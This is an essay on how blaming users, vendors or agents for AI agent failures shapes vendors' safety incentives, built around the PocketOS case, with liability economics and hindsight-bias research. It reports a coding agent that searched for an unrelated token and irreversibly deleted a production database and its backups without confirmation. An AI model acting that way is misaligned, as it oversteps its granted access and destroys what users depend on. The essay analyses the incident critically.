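# How public blame for AI agent failures affects companies' incentives to make agents safe

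## The question and the parties who can be blamed

An AI agent is a system that acts through tools on someone's behalf, for instance by running commands, changing files or sending mail. Agents sometimes do harm that the user, meaning the person or organisation that set them to work and gave them access, never intended. People then usually disagree about whether to blame the user, the vendor (the company that builds or sells the agent or the model inside it) or the agent itself. A company that expects its customers to take the blame for its product's failures may see less reason to spend money on preventing them. Whether public blame affects companies in this way is an open question, and a case from April 2026 shows why it is hard to answer.

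### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. The agent was Anysphere's coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), which he published on X the next day. He wrote that the task was routine until the agent hit a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details did not work.

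The agent then searched for other credentials and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. (An API lets programs send commands to a service, and a token is a string of characters that authorizes them to do so.) Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, but it also allowed that data to be deleted. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, volumeDelete, which erased the storage volume holding the production database, the live one that customers depended on. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's API did not require confirmation. It also erased the backups stored on the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

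Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It generated a contrite reply stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The reply included the line "I violated every principle I was given." Crane called the reply a confession, and some headlines called it an apology.

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, warned that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), a paper on the psychological vocabulary people use for agents, calls such self-explanation "a post-hoc mirage" and argues that regulators should rely on logs recorded at the time. A language model writes its explanation after the event, in answer to a question that presumes guilt. The safety rule in the agent's reply also forbids destructive *git* commands,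 and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. Git is the program developers use to track versions of their code. Several news reports dropped the word "git" and described a general ban on destructive actions, which makes the disobedience look clearer than the rule's wording supports.

### What the reports disagree about

On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Many accounts of the incident end around there. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public incident database, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" but omits that the data was later recovered.

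Railway restored the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday, while *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) dates it to Monday, possibly because of time zones. On 4 May, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) still described PocketOS as recovering from its three-month-old backup, though the article also quotes Railway saying it had restored the data. The two versions are compatible because the old backup got customers working again on Saturday, with large gaps, and Railway's copy filled the gaps a day or two later.

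The 30-hour figure in Crane's post is how long he had waited for a firm answer from Railway, but Farrant and the OECD record reported it as the length of an outage. By the time Crane posted, the service was running again on old data, though the missing records were unavailable for roughly two days. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in direct contact. Railway's spokeswoman told Chandler that much of the delay occurred because a support engineer thought a colleague already had the ticket. So a good part of the damage came from a help-desk mix-up, and no improvement to the agent would have shortened that delay.

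Reporters also differ on whether PocketOS gave the agent access to live systems. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says that PocketOS ran the agent against live infrastructure. Crane denied this, and Railway's own account supports him about the token, saying that the agent found it stored on the user's machine. Leaving a token where an agent can find it is probably a lesser fault than giving it to the agent.

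Some reports mixed up the companies. Mallett (2026) wrote in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib at one point describes Cursor as Railway's product. Readers who believed either claim would have blamed the wrong firm.

### What each party could have done

PocketOS, the user, could have kept the token out of any file the agent could read and kept a recent copy of its data with a second provider. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) recommends that every company keep separate backups and use tokens that can do only what the task needs. Crane says in defence that nobody at PocketOS knew how much the token could do. His defence on the backups is weaker, since he himself quotes the warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

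Railway, the hosting company, already gave customers a 48-hour grace period to undo the deletion of a volume, as Abdelwahab describes in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an engineering article from before the incident. But the grace period covered only deletions made through Railway's dashboard. The API endpoint the agent called (the address that accepts the deletion command) deleted volumes immediately. Railway also knew that customers could lose data this way. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had erased the wrong production volume through the same command. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the grace period applied only to the dashboard.

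Crane and Railway contradict each other about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by environment or resource. In Railway's article on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token, including one limited to a single project and environment. But Abdelwahab also concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and steered people towards too much access, which grants most of Crane's point.

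Anysphere, the tool vendor, could have made Cursor stop and ask before sending a command that destroys data. A technical limit like this, which blocks, delays or asks for confirmation of a risky action, is called a guardrail. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising "Destructive Guardrails" for this purpose. He does not say whether his set-up had them switched on, and the case against Anysphere depends a good deal on that.

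Anthropic, the model developer, had some warning. In the system card for Opus 4.6, a safety document from February 2026, it reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" but judged that this did not affect the decision to release the model. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company more specifically describing the same model's "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens in internal pilot usage", which is very close to what happened at PocketOS. Anthropic could have trained the model further to reduce this tendency, or directly warned toolmakers and customers, who were unlikely to read a long technical document.

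The agent can also be blamed, because it could have stopped and asked. But it has no money or reputation of its own to lose, and any lasting change in its behaviour has to come from Anthropic or Anysphere. Blaming only the agent therefore doesn't identify anyone who can fix the problem.

### Two readings of the same event

Crane presented the failure as an industry problem, writing that the industry was connecting agents to live systems "faster than it's building the safety architecture" to make those connections safe. He asked for confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations, backups stored separately from the original data, and published recovery times. He also wanted vendors to stop relying on system prompts, the written instructions they give the model, because a model can fail to follow them. His post drew more than 6.8 million views.

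Many of those viewers blamed Crane. Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, quoted the most viral reply, which called the post a scathing indictment of AI and "also 100% this guy's fault". Boran largely agreed that Crane was at fault. She accepted that Railway's backups and Cursor's record were real problems, but argued that someone who leaves an all-powerful token within reach of an unsupervised agent has set up the accident. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that Crane answered critics who said he had granted too much access with "Didn't give it access, it found it".

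In *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters*, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that blaming users is "half" right. He argued that the user should have had separate backups, as every experienced programmer should know, but that a new generation of "vibe coders", who leave the programming to an AI, does not know this. He also quoted a complaint that people credit the model for successes but blame the human for failures.

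The best argument for blaming Crane is the lack of a backup stored elsewhere. Keeping one is old advice that has nothing to do with AI, and it would have made the deletion a nuisance, whoever or whatever caused it. The token is less certain grounds for blame. It looks like an obvious hazard now, but people tend to judge an outcome as more foreseeable after it has happened (hindsight bias), so that impression is unreliable. The strongest fact in Crane's defense, which he does not mention, is that another customer had already lost data through the same unprotected endpoint.

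### Cause, blame and prevention

Much of the disagreement came from people answering different questions, one of which was who caused the harm. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on reconstructing losses that involve AI, treats PocketOS as a layered failure in which the agent could reach a powerful token and the hosting company kept the data and its backups where one command could destroy both. Crane would have been much better off if either condition had been absent or if the agent had not guessed. The harm therefore had several causes, and identifying them does not settle who was at fault.

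Blame asks for more than causation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, draws on a psychological theory called the path model, in which blame for an unintended harm depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and was able to. By that test PocketOS and Railway both carry some. The rental businesses carry none, though they lost a Saturday's work. (Who should pay them is a further matter again, and it depends on their contracts with PocketOS.)

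The party that can prevent future failures may not be the one blamed for a past failure, as Railway's case shows. In a statement to ABC News, Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, which places the problem with the customer and the machine. But the same statement announced that Railway had repaired its endpoint. The company's earlier article had instead blamed the tools for accidental deletion, saying it "isn't a skill issue".

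Users can also blame themselves. Chandler reports that in March 2026 the developer Alexey Grigorev lost a production database to a different coding agent, Claude Code, and blamed himself for relying on it too much. His remedies were more backups, restore tests and deletion protection in his own systems. These were sensible steps that protected Grigorev, but they didn't change the agent, so they did nothing to protect its next user.

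In the worrying version of this pattern, a human takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which absorbs a crash to protect the people inside. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's bad advice. Crane fits only in part, because he had little control over the agent's choices or Railway's endpoint but full control over whether he kept a second backup.

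### The claim as a chain

The worry about blaming users rests on a chain with four links, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. An agent failure happens. Incident records and technical investigations can show what caused it and which party could have stopped it.
2. The public blames someone. Experiments show how people assign fault when they read about a harm, and studies of news coverage and online comment show what they say outside the laboratory.
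3. Blame costs the vendor something, such as customers, a lawsuit, a lower share price or harsher contract terms. Financial studies and court records bear on this.
4. The vendor changes the product. Companies' own postmortems and release notes can show a change, and older industries offer a longer record of what made manufacturers redesign things.

If people habitually blame users, the chain should break between the second link and the third, because the vendor bears little of the cost. Economic theory predicts when this should reduce the vendor's spending on safety. No study found so far follows a set of failures through all four links, so the evidence has to come from studies that each cover part of the chain.

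PocketOS looks like a natural test of whether public blame changes a company's behavior, because Railway handled the same kind of loss twice. Railway told the customer of 13 April that the data was gone, and an automatic message later closed the thread. After Crane's post went viral, Railway recovered his data and within days extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay was still in place when a customer reported it as a bug in a later support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, which illustrates how guardrails can make a product less convenient.

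Publicity is a plausible reason for the different treatment, but two cases are not enough to establish it. Cooper said that improvements to the platform were already under way, and a second loss in two weeks might have prompted the repair even without publicity. The third link is not visible either. Crane had contacted lawyers and told readers to reconsider using Railway, but was praising the company within days, and none of the coverage mentions lost revenue.

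The repair also came while a large part of the audience was blaming Crane, so blaming the user did not stop it. But Railway was the hosting company, and the claim concerns whoever makes the agent. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had found no statement from the companies on that side, Cursor and Anthropic, about their part in the deletion.

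## The economic argument: when blame makes safety worth paying for

Anysphere and Anthropic could both have made the PocketOS deletion less likely, but doing so would have cost them money. Economists have a well-developed theory of when a company will spend money on precautions. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi began it in the 1960s by treating accident law as a source of incentives, and Steven Shavell gave it much of its present form. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) starts from the single goal of minimizing what everyone spends on precautions plus the expected cost (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability) of the accidents that still happen. On this view, some accidents are worth tolerating because preventing them would cost more than the accidents themselves.

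A vendor has a narrower goal, since it counts only the costs that reach it. It will pay for a guardrail when

G < s × L

where G is the cost of the guardrail, L is the expected loss that the guardrail prevents and s is the share of that loss the vendor bears. The vendor's share can take the form of court damages, refunds or lost sales. A vendor with a share of zero has no reason to build anything, however large the losses are.

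Public blame matters in this theory only if it changes the share s, for instance by encouraging customers to sue or leave. The theory explains how a vendor responds to a given share, but not whether blame changes that share.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's reasoning to agents and warns that any party not exposed to a loss will underinvest in preventing it. In its example, which resembles a moral crumple zone, the human supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to the loss, but the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

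### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose customers run an agent for ten million sessions a year, and it takes a destructive action once in every 100,000 sessions, or 100 times a year. If each destructive action costs $20,000, the losses come to $2.0m a year.

The vendor can build a guardrail, such as a confirmation step that the agent cannot complete by itself, for $0.5m a year. The guardrail prevents 80% of the losses. Users can keep separate backups, which cost them $0.1m a year in total and halve any remaining losses.

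| Precautions | Spending | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Backups only | $0.1m | $1.0m | $1.1m |
| Guardrail only | $0.5m | $0.4m | $0.9m |
| Both | $0.6m | $0.2m | $0.8m |

The best outcome is to have both, which is a problem for a popular approach that assigns responsibility to the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) trace the idea to Calabresi, who argued that courts should make this party pay because the people involved usually cannot bargain about precautions before an accident. Calabresi and Hirschoff used the same idea to defend a test for strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

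The idea works well when either side could remove the risk alone. In Shavell's illustration, one party can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10 and the other by spending 20, so only the first should act. But Shavell warns that the idea misleads when both sides should do something, and agents seem to be such a case. In the example, backups are by far the cheapest precaution, which seems to make the user the responsible party. But if only one precaution is allowed, the guardrail is the better choice, which would make it the vendor. Holding only one of them responsible loses the other's contribution.

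The cheapest remedy also depends on how many accidents it has to cover. For the PocketOS deletion alone, it was probably a second backup. But a vendor that adds a confirmation step pays for it once and protects all its customers, including those who would never have made a backup.

### Why splitting the blame does not work

An obvious compromise is to divide each loss in a fixed proportion. In the example, no proportion gets both precautions.

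If users already have backups, the guardrail reduces the annual loss from $1.0m to $0.2m. It costs the vendor $0.5m, so the vendor must bear at least 62.5% of the loss for its share of the $0.8m saving to cover that cost. If the guardrail already exists, backups cost users $0.1m and reduce the loss from $0.4m to $0.2m. Users will keep them only if they bear at least half of the loss, which leaves the vendor with at most 50%. No split of the loss can therefore make it worthwhile both for the vendor to pay for the guardrail and for users to keep backups.

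If the vendor's share is below 50%, the vendor builds nothing and the users keep backups, at a total cost of $1.1m. If its share is above 62.5%, the vendor builds the guardrail and the users drop their backups, at a total cost of $0.9m. Between those two shares, either outcome is possible, because each side would rather leave the work to the other.

These thresholds depend on the invented numbers. If the guardrail cost $0.3m, the vendor would need to bear only 37.5% of the loss, and any share between that and 50% would produce both precautions. But the underlying problem is more general. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that when both sides can adjust their care gradually, every fixed split gives both too little incentive, because each pays the full cost of its own care but saves only part of the loss it prevents. A vendor that bears half the loss stops spending when its last dollar prevents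 two dollars of harm, and users who bear the other half stop at the same point.

A better rule makes the vendor pay for the whole loss if it left out the guardrail, and for none of it if it built one. Leaving the guardrail out would then cost the vendor at least $1.0m a year, so it spends the $0.5m to build it. Users bear the remaining $0.4m loss, so they spend $0.1m on backups to save $0.2m. With both precautions in place, the total cost is $0.8m. Lawyers call this a negligence rule, and Shavell shows that it gives both sides the right incentive to take care whenever the court sets the required level of care correctly.

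Habitual blame works like a fixed split of responsibility because it ignores how the product was built. If people blame the user after every agent failure, whether or not the tool asked for confirmation, the vendor gets no credit for making it ask. If they first check what the vendor did, they can still put most of the blame on the user in many cases without weakening the vendor's incentive to make the tool safe.

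Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a similar condition for agents that operate a user's online accounts. A platform could refuse an agent only if it failed to meet checkable standards for authorization, security and record-keeping. They argue that without a condition like this, agent providers will spend too little on safety, because part of the benefit goes to other people.

A conditional rule is hard to apply because somebody has to know what the vendor should have done. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in 1947, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. To apply this to a coding agent, a court would need to know how often the agent destroys data and how much a confirmation step would slow other users down. People judging the vendor on X would need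 the same information but are less likely to look for it.

Some precautions are also hard to see from outside. Users can check whether Cursor asks before it deletes a storage volume, but outsiders would struggle to judge how hard Anthropic tried to train its model not to look for tokens. Shavell points out that a negligence rule gives firms little reason to take precautions that a court cannot observe. Strict liability avoids this problem, because a vendor that pays for every loss has a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, visible or not. But in its simplest form, strict liability also removes users' reason to keep backups.

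### Would users pay for safety anyway?

In the argument so far, the vendor has built the guardrail only when somebody threatened it with a loss. It might also build one because customers would pay for it. If users expect to bear the losses from agent failures, a safer agent is worth more to them, and the vendor can charge more for it. Blaming users would then not reduce safety, and might even improve it by making them choosier.

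*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and saves its owner $100 in accident losses. A buyer who knows this will pay the extra $25, so the manufacturer fits the guard without the threat of a lawsuit. The same reasoning applies to the invented agent. The guardrail saves users who keep backups and bear every loss $0.8m a year, or 8 cents a session across ten million sessions. It costs the vendor 5 cents a session. At any price between 5 and 8 cents, the vendor and its users both gain, and a rival without the guardrail loses customers.

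Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, formalize this argument. For each unit sold, let u be the customer's expected loss, v the firm's expected liability cost and c the production cost. The customer subtracts u from what they will pay, and the firm pays v and c itself, so its profit depends on the sum u + v + c. Moving a dollar from v to u doesn't change that profit, because the firm saves a dollar in damages and loses a dollar in price. This holds for both a monopolist and a firm with many competitors. Daughety and Reinganum find that, because lawsuits cost money, society does best in this ideal case when firms have no liability.

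Buyers sometimes react strongly to danger. Polinsky and Shavell report that Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Audi's American sales fell by 69% between 1985 and 1988, after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, and a US study later blamed the drivers. The Audi case suggests that blaming users does not always protect a company. Buyers stayed away because they were afraid of the cars, which they could be without first deciding whose fault the accidents were.

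This objection is strong. If users know the risks and can compare products, it hardly matters whom the public blames. The case against blaming users therefore depends on how little real users know about the risks and how poorly they can compare products.

### Where the market stops working

Suppose users underestimate their losses by half. They then value the guardrail at $0.4m, less than the $0.5m it costs, so the vendor cannot recover the money and doesn't build it. Users need to recognize at least 62.5% of their true losses for the guardrail to pay for itself. The threshold is the same as before because losses that users overlook give the vendor no more incentive to build the guardrail than losses it does not have to pay for.

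Shavell sees no general tendency for customers to underestimate or overestimate risks, and notes that people may exaggerate vivid ones such as plane crashes. He also expects commercial customers to be better informed, because they buy often and in quantity. That fits large firms with security teams better than it fits the vibe coders Marcus worried about.

Users will not learn much from personal experience either. Someone who runs 1,000 sessions a year with the invented agent would see one destructive action per century, on average. Users therefore have to learn from other people's accidents, and blame may do a second kind of harm by making them less likely to do so. A developer who reads about PocketOS and concludes that Crane was careless may decide that the story doesn't apply to careful people, and most developers presumably consider themselves careful. Blaming the user would then make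 users less aware of the risk, while the market argument relies on that awareness to conclude that blaming them is harmless. This is a conjecture, but if it is true, it seriously weakens the market argument.

When buyers underestimate their losses, one remedy is to make producers pay for them. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* finds that strict liability then gives producers the right incentive to prevent accidents. But a producer with market power already sells too little, and strict liability does not correct this. With enough market power, a negligence rule is better.

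Users might also know the average risk but be unable to tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. A vendor that builds the guardrail must charge 5 cents more per session than a rival whose product looks the same. Buyers have no reason to pay the difference, so the careful vendor loses sales. Shavell concludes that no firm will take care in this situation unless it is liable. Advertising helps only if buyers can believe it, and few customers can measure how well Cursor's "Destructive Guardrails" work before they need them.

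One solution is a warranty, which costs a vendor less to honor if its product is safe. Shavell describes a commercial freezer with a warranty that covers the motor but excludes the coolant system. This encourages the manufacturer to build a good motor and the owner to look after the coolant. An agent vendor could similarly cover deletions that its confirmation step should have stopped, and exclude data that the user never backed up. But customers who underestimate a risk won't pay for a warranty against it, so warranties help least when customers badly underestimate the risk.

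An agent can also harm people who never bought it. The rental businesses, for example, had no say in which coding tool PocketOS used. Polinsky and Shavell accept that market forces do not penalize a firm for harm to strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, and think the case for liability is stronger in such cases. The rental businesses could complain to PocketOS, which could complain to its suppliers, but PocketOS would pay for a safer tool only to the extent that it lost money itself. In the example, if more than 37.5% of each loss falls on outsiders whom users do not compensate, even perfectly informed users will value the guardrail at less than its cost.

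Polinsky and Shavell also expect market pressure to be weak when harms are small, rare, slow to appear, hard to trace or concealed. They expect it to be stronger for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch them closely. Agents fit both descriptions. Crane's post about one deleted database drew millions of views, but four organizations contributed to the failure, and some reporters confused them with one another.

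A further difficulty is that the company best able to change a model may not be the one that customers pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms, which build products on its model and bear the costs of accidents. The developer benefits from a safer model only through higher fees, which it negotiates with each firm separately. It therefore captures only part of the value it creates, and may spend less on safety than the firms would collectively be willing to pay for. Competition among the firms, by contrast, generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit.

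Tsoy's model also gives a rough idea of what happens when blame moves away from these firms. If they do the extra safety training themselves, the total amount of training they want is

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b measures the cost to the firm of the accidents that training could prevent, β how quickly training reduces accidents, A how sensitive profits are to costs and λ the price of training data. Tsoy considers fines, which raise b. Shifting blame from the firms to their users would lower it. If β is 1, halving b reduces the amount of training by about 29%. The direction of this effect deserves more trust than its size, since Tsoy's equations describe everyday errors such as bad advice, and the figure depends heavily on β.

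### When vendors take all the blame

One drawback of blaming vendors for everything is that users become careless. In the example, a vendor that bears every loss builds the guardrail, but users who expect full repayment have no reason to spend $0.1m on backups, so the total cost is $0.9m instead of $0.8m. Shavell reaches the same result for accidents in general, and adds that manufacturers may then overbuild their products to compensate for careless users. If owners of water heaters stop draining them and checking for leaks, manufacturers may add safety features that cost more than the owners' care would have. An overbuilt agent might ask permission before every trivial command.

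Users may not become as careless as the result suggests, because it assumes that they recover everything they lose. Shavell notes that people who expect less than full compensation still have a reason to be careful. Even if the vendor pays generously, few users who lose a database will recover the lost time or their customers' goodwill. Carelessness is also the smaller problem in the invented example, where putting every loss on the vendor costs $0.1m more than the best outcome, while putting every loss on users costs $0.3m more if they will not pay for the guardrail. The ranking could reverse with a weaker guardrail or better backups.

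A more serious worry is that vendors will stop looking for problems, or stop disclosing what they find. Shavell observes that a firm may prefer not to investigate a risk because doing so may create evidence that it could have reduced that risk. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 shows how this could happen with agents, since its warning about overly agentic behavior is now one of the better arguments that the company should have done more. Critics of a rival that ran no such tests would have no comparable warning to quote. Companies will publish fewer warnings if the public punishes those that publish them more than those that never looked.

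Vendors can also respond by withdrawing useful features. Schäfer and Schönenberger write that many manufacturers facing very high product liability insurance premiums left their markets entirely, and in Tsoy's model overly strict safety rules can drive the developer out. Suppose users of the invented agent value its ability to work unattended at 20 cents a session, but the vendor can charge only 6 cents for it. With the guardrail and no backups, a fully liable vendor pays 9 cents a session, 5 for the guardrail and 4 for the remaining losses. It will remove the feature, even though users value it at more than twice its cost.

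Erratic blame can also make vendors overcautious. In one of Shavell's examples, a moderate level of care costs 3 and is best for society, while a high level costs 5. If there is a one-in-three chance that a court will mistake moderate care for no care, the firm is better off paying for the high level. A vendor that cannot predict when the public will blame it is in a similar position, and may add confirmation steps mainly because they will look good after an accident.

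## Experiments on hindsight, outcomes and blame

A vendor may find public blame hard to predict partly because people usually judge a precaution after they know about an accident. For half a century, psychologists have studied how that knowledge changes people's judgments. Their experiments are relevant to the second link of the chain, public blame, but not to the later links.

### Knowing how it ended

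*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the first experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war that began in 1814 between Britain and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only this passage. The others also read a sentence presenting one of the four outcomes as the true one, and Fischhoff varied which one.

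Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment. In all of them, people who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who were not, even when the reported outcome was false. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

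Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact much more relevant than those who believed the Gurkas had. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and this warning presumably also seemed more important once people knew the outcome.

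People find it hard to ignore this knowledge. When Fischhoff asked students who knew the outcome to guess how others had answered without knowing it, the average rise was still 8.7 points. Anyone who judges what Crane should have foreseen faces much the same task.

Hindsight bias is real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which is about the same size. Both reviews found larger effects for "almanac" questions about general knowledge, so the average may overstate the bias in judgments about accidents.

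Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 participants, finding an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a pooled effect of 0.12. The paper on the other failure has a very similar title and may be an earlier report of the same study.

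### The same precaution before and after a flood

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested whether hindsight makes a reasonable decision look negligent. In the experiment, 76 Stanford students heard recorded testimony about a city with a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost $1m. Under Learned Hand's formula, the operator was worth paying for if the chance of a flood exceeded 10% a year, and the instructions gave the students this threshold.

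One group of students acted as a planning committee, and 24% of them voted to hire an operator. The other students acted as jurors after the city had decided against hiring one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The jurors heard almost identical evidence, but 57% of them held the city responsible.

The judge also warned roughly half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. This made no real difference, and 56% of these jurors still found against the city. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

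The experiment was small, and a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also note that the committee may have been the group that was wrong, because people may underestimate the risk of disasters that have not happened yet. If users and vendors underestimate the risks of agents before an accident, the harsher judgments afterwards could be more accurate.

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, studied the problem on a larger scale, with ten experiments and 2,043 participants. In the first, participants read about a farmer who housed fruit pickers near a river and spent her flood-protection budget on their kitchens. Some read that the river stayed low, and others that a flood killed a worker and his two children. The second group blamed the farmer more. The statistical analysis suggests they did so because they thought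 she had less reason to expect a dry year, and therefore considered her more negligent. The punishment they chose depended much more directly on the harm itself.

The effect was much weaker when the same participants judged both versions. News readers rarely get that comparison, because the press doesn't report cases where a user has no backup but loses nothing. The most effective remedy Kneer and Skoczeń tried was having an expert state how likely the harm had been before it happened. To apply this remedy to AI agents, someone would need to know how often they destroy data and publish the figure.

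Professional training does not remove the bias. In two studies with a total of 1,729 participants, Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020, *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*) found that legal professionals judged a director's actions more harshly, and a bankruptcy as more foreseeable, when they knew the company had failed. In *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*, 157 American state judges showed the same bias against auditors, although one of two methods for reducing it made their verdicts significantly more favorable to the auditors.

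### Judging a decision by its luck

Hindsight bias makes a harm seem more probable. People can also judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even when they know the exact odds. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this effect, called outcome bias, with medical decisions and gambles. In one case, twenty students rated a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died.

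The gambles are a cleaner test, because a fair roulette wheel decided the result and nobody could have known more than the odds. A man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his thinking at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. People can show the bias even if they reject judging by outcomes. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the medical experiment, and seven said that outcomes should not count, but those seven also showed the bias.

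*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The outcome's effect on ratings of the decision was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. Both figures are much larger than the average for hindsight bias, though they come from a single scenario. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. The 44 who thought it should not count still rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded.

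Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can reasonably count against a decision if the observer knows less than the person who made it. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticizes courts for not considering this systematically. Someone who knows only that an agent deleted a database has some reason to suspect that the user, the vendor or both took poor precautions. But someone who already knows the precautions and the odds should not think worse of either party because of the deletion.

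### Character and self-protection

Two older ideas in psychology seem to predict more directly that people will blame users. One is that observers explain conduct by a person's character and overlook the situation. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris showed students essays for or against Fidel Castro. The students tended to think the writers believed what they wrote, even when the students knew the writers had been assigned a side. An observer with this tendency would see Crane as careless and overlook the token form that steered him towards too much access.

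Researchers dispute how general the tendency is. A related theory holds that people explain their own conduct by circumstances and other people's by character. In a 2006 meta-analysis, the psychologist Bertram Malle found almost no such difference on average, but he did find one for negative events, which include agent failures.

Defensive attribution is the idea that people assign responsibility in a way that makes them feel safer. According to Baron and Hershey, Elaine Walster found in 1966 that people held a driver more responsible for an accident when it caused more damage. She suggested that people wanted to believe such accidents were controllable. Kelly Shaver argued in 1970 that people are also reluctant to blame someone like themselves, because they could be blamed for the same thing one day.

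Walster's version predicts that a developer who reads about PocketOS will blame Crane, because it is comforting to think that a careful person would have kept the data. Shaver's predicts that the developer will excuse Crane as a fellow developer and may look for fault at Railway or Anysphere instead.

The evidence for either version is weak. Jerry Burger's 1981 meta-analysis of defensive attribution found only a slight tendency to hold people more responsible for severe accidents. Aiyer and colleagues found that participants rated the decision-maker as more responsible after a successful operation than after a failed one. "Responsible" can mean deserving credit as well as blame, so ratings of responsibility alone are hard to interpret.

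### From harm to blame, step by step

Malle and his colleagues also developed the path model of blame, mentioned earlier in connection with PocketOS. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes four main steps in the model for an unintended harm. Suppose a wedding photographer asks an agent to free up space on her laptop. The agent deletes a folder of a couple's pictures without asking for confirmation, and she has no backup.

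1. Causality: did the party contribute to the harm? The photographer set the agent to work and kept only one copy. The vendor sold an agent that deletes folders without asking.
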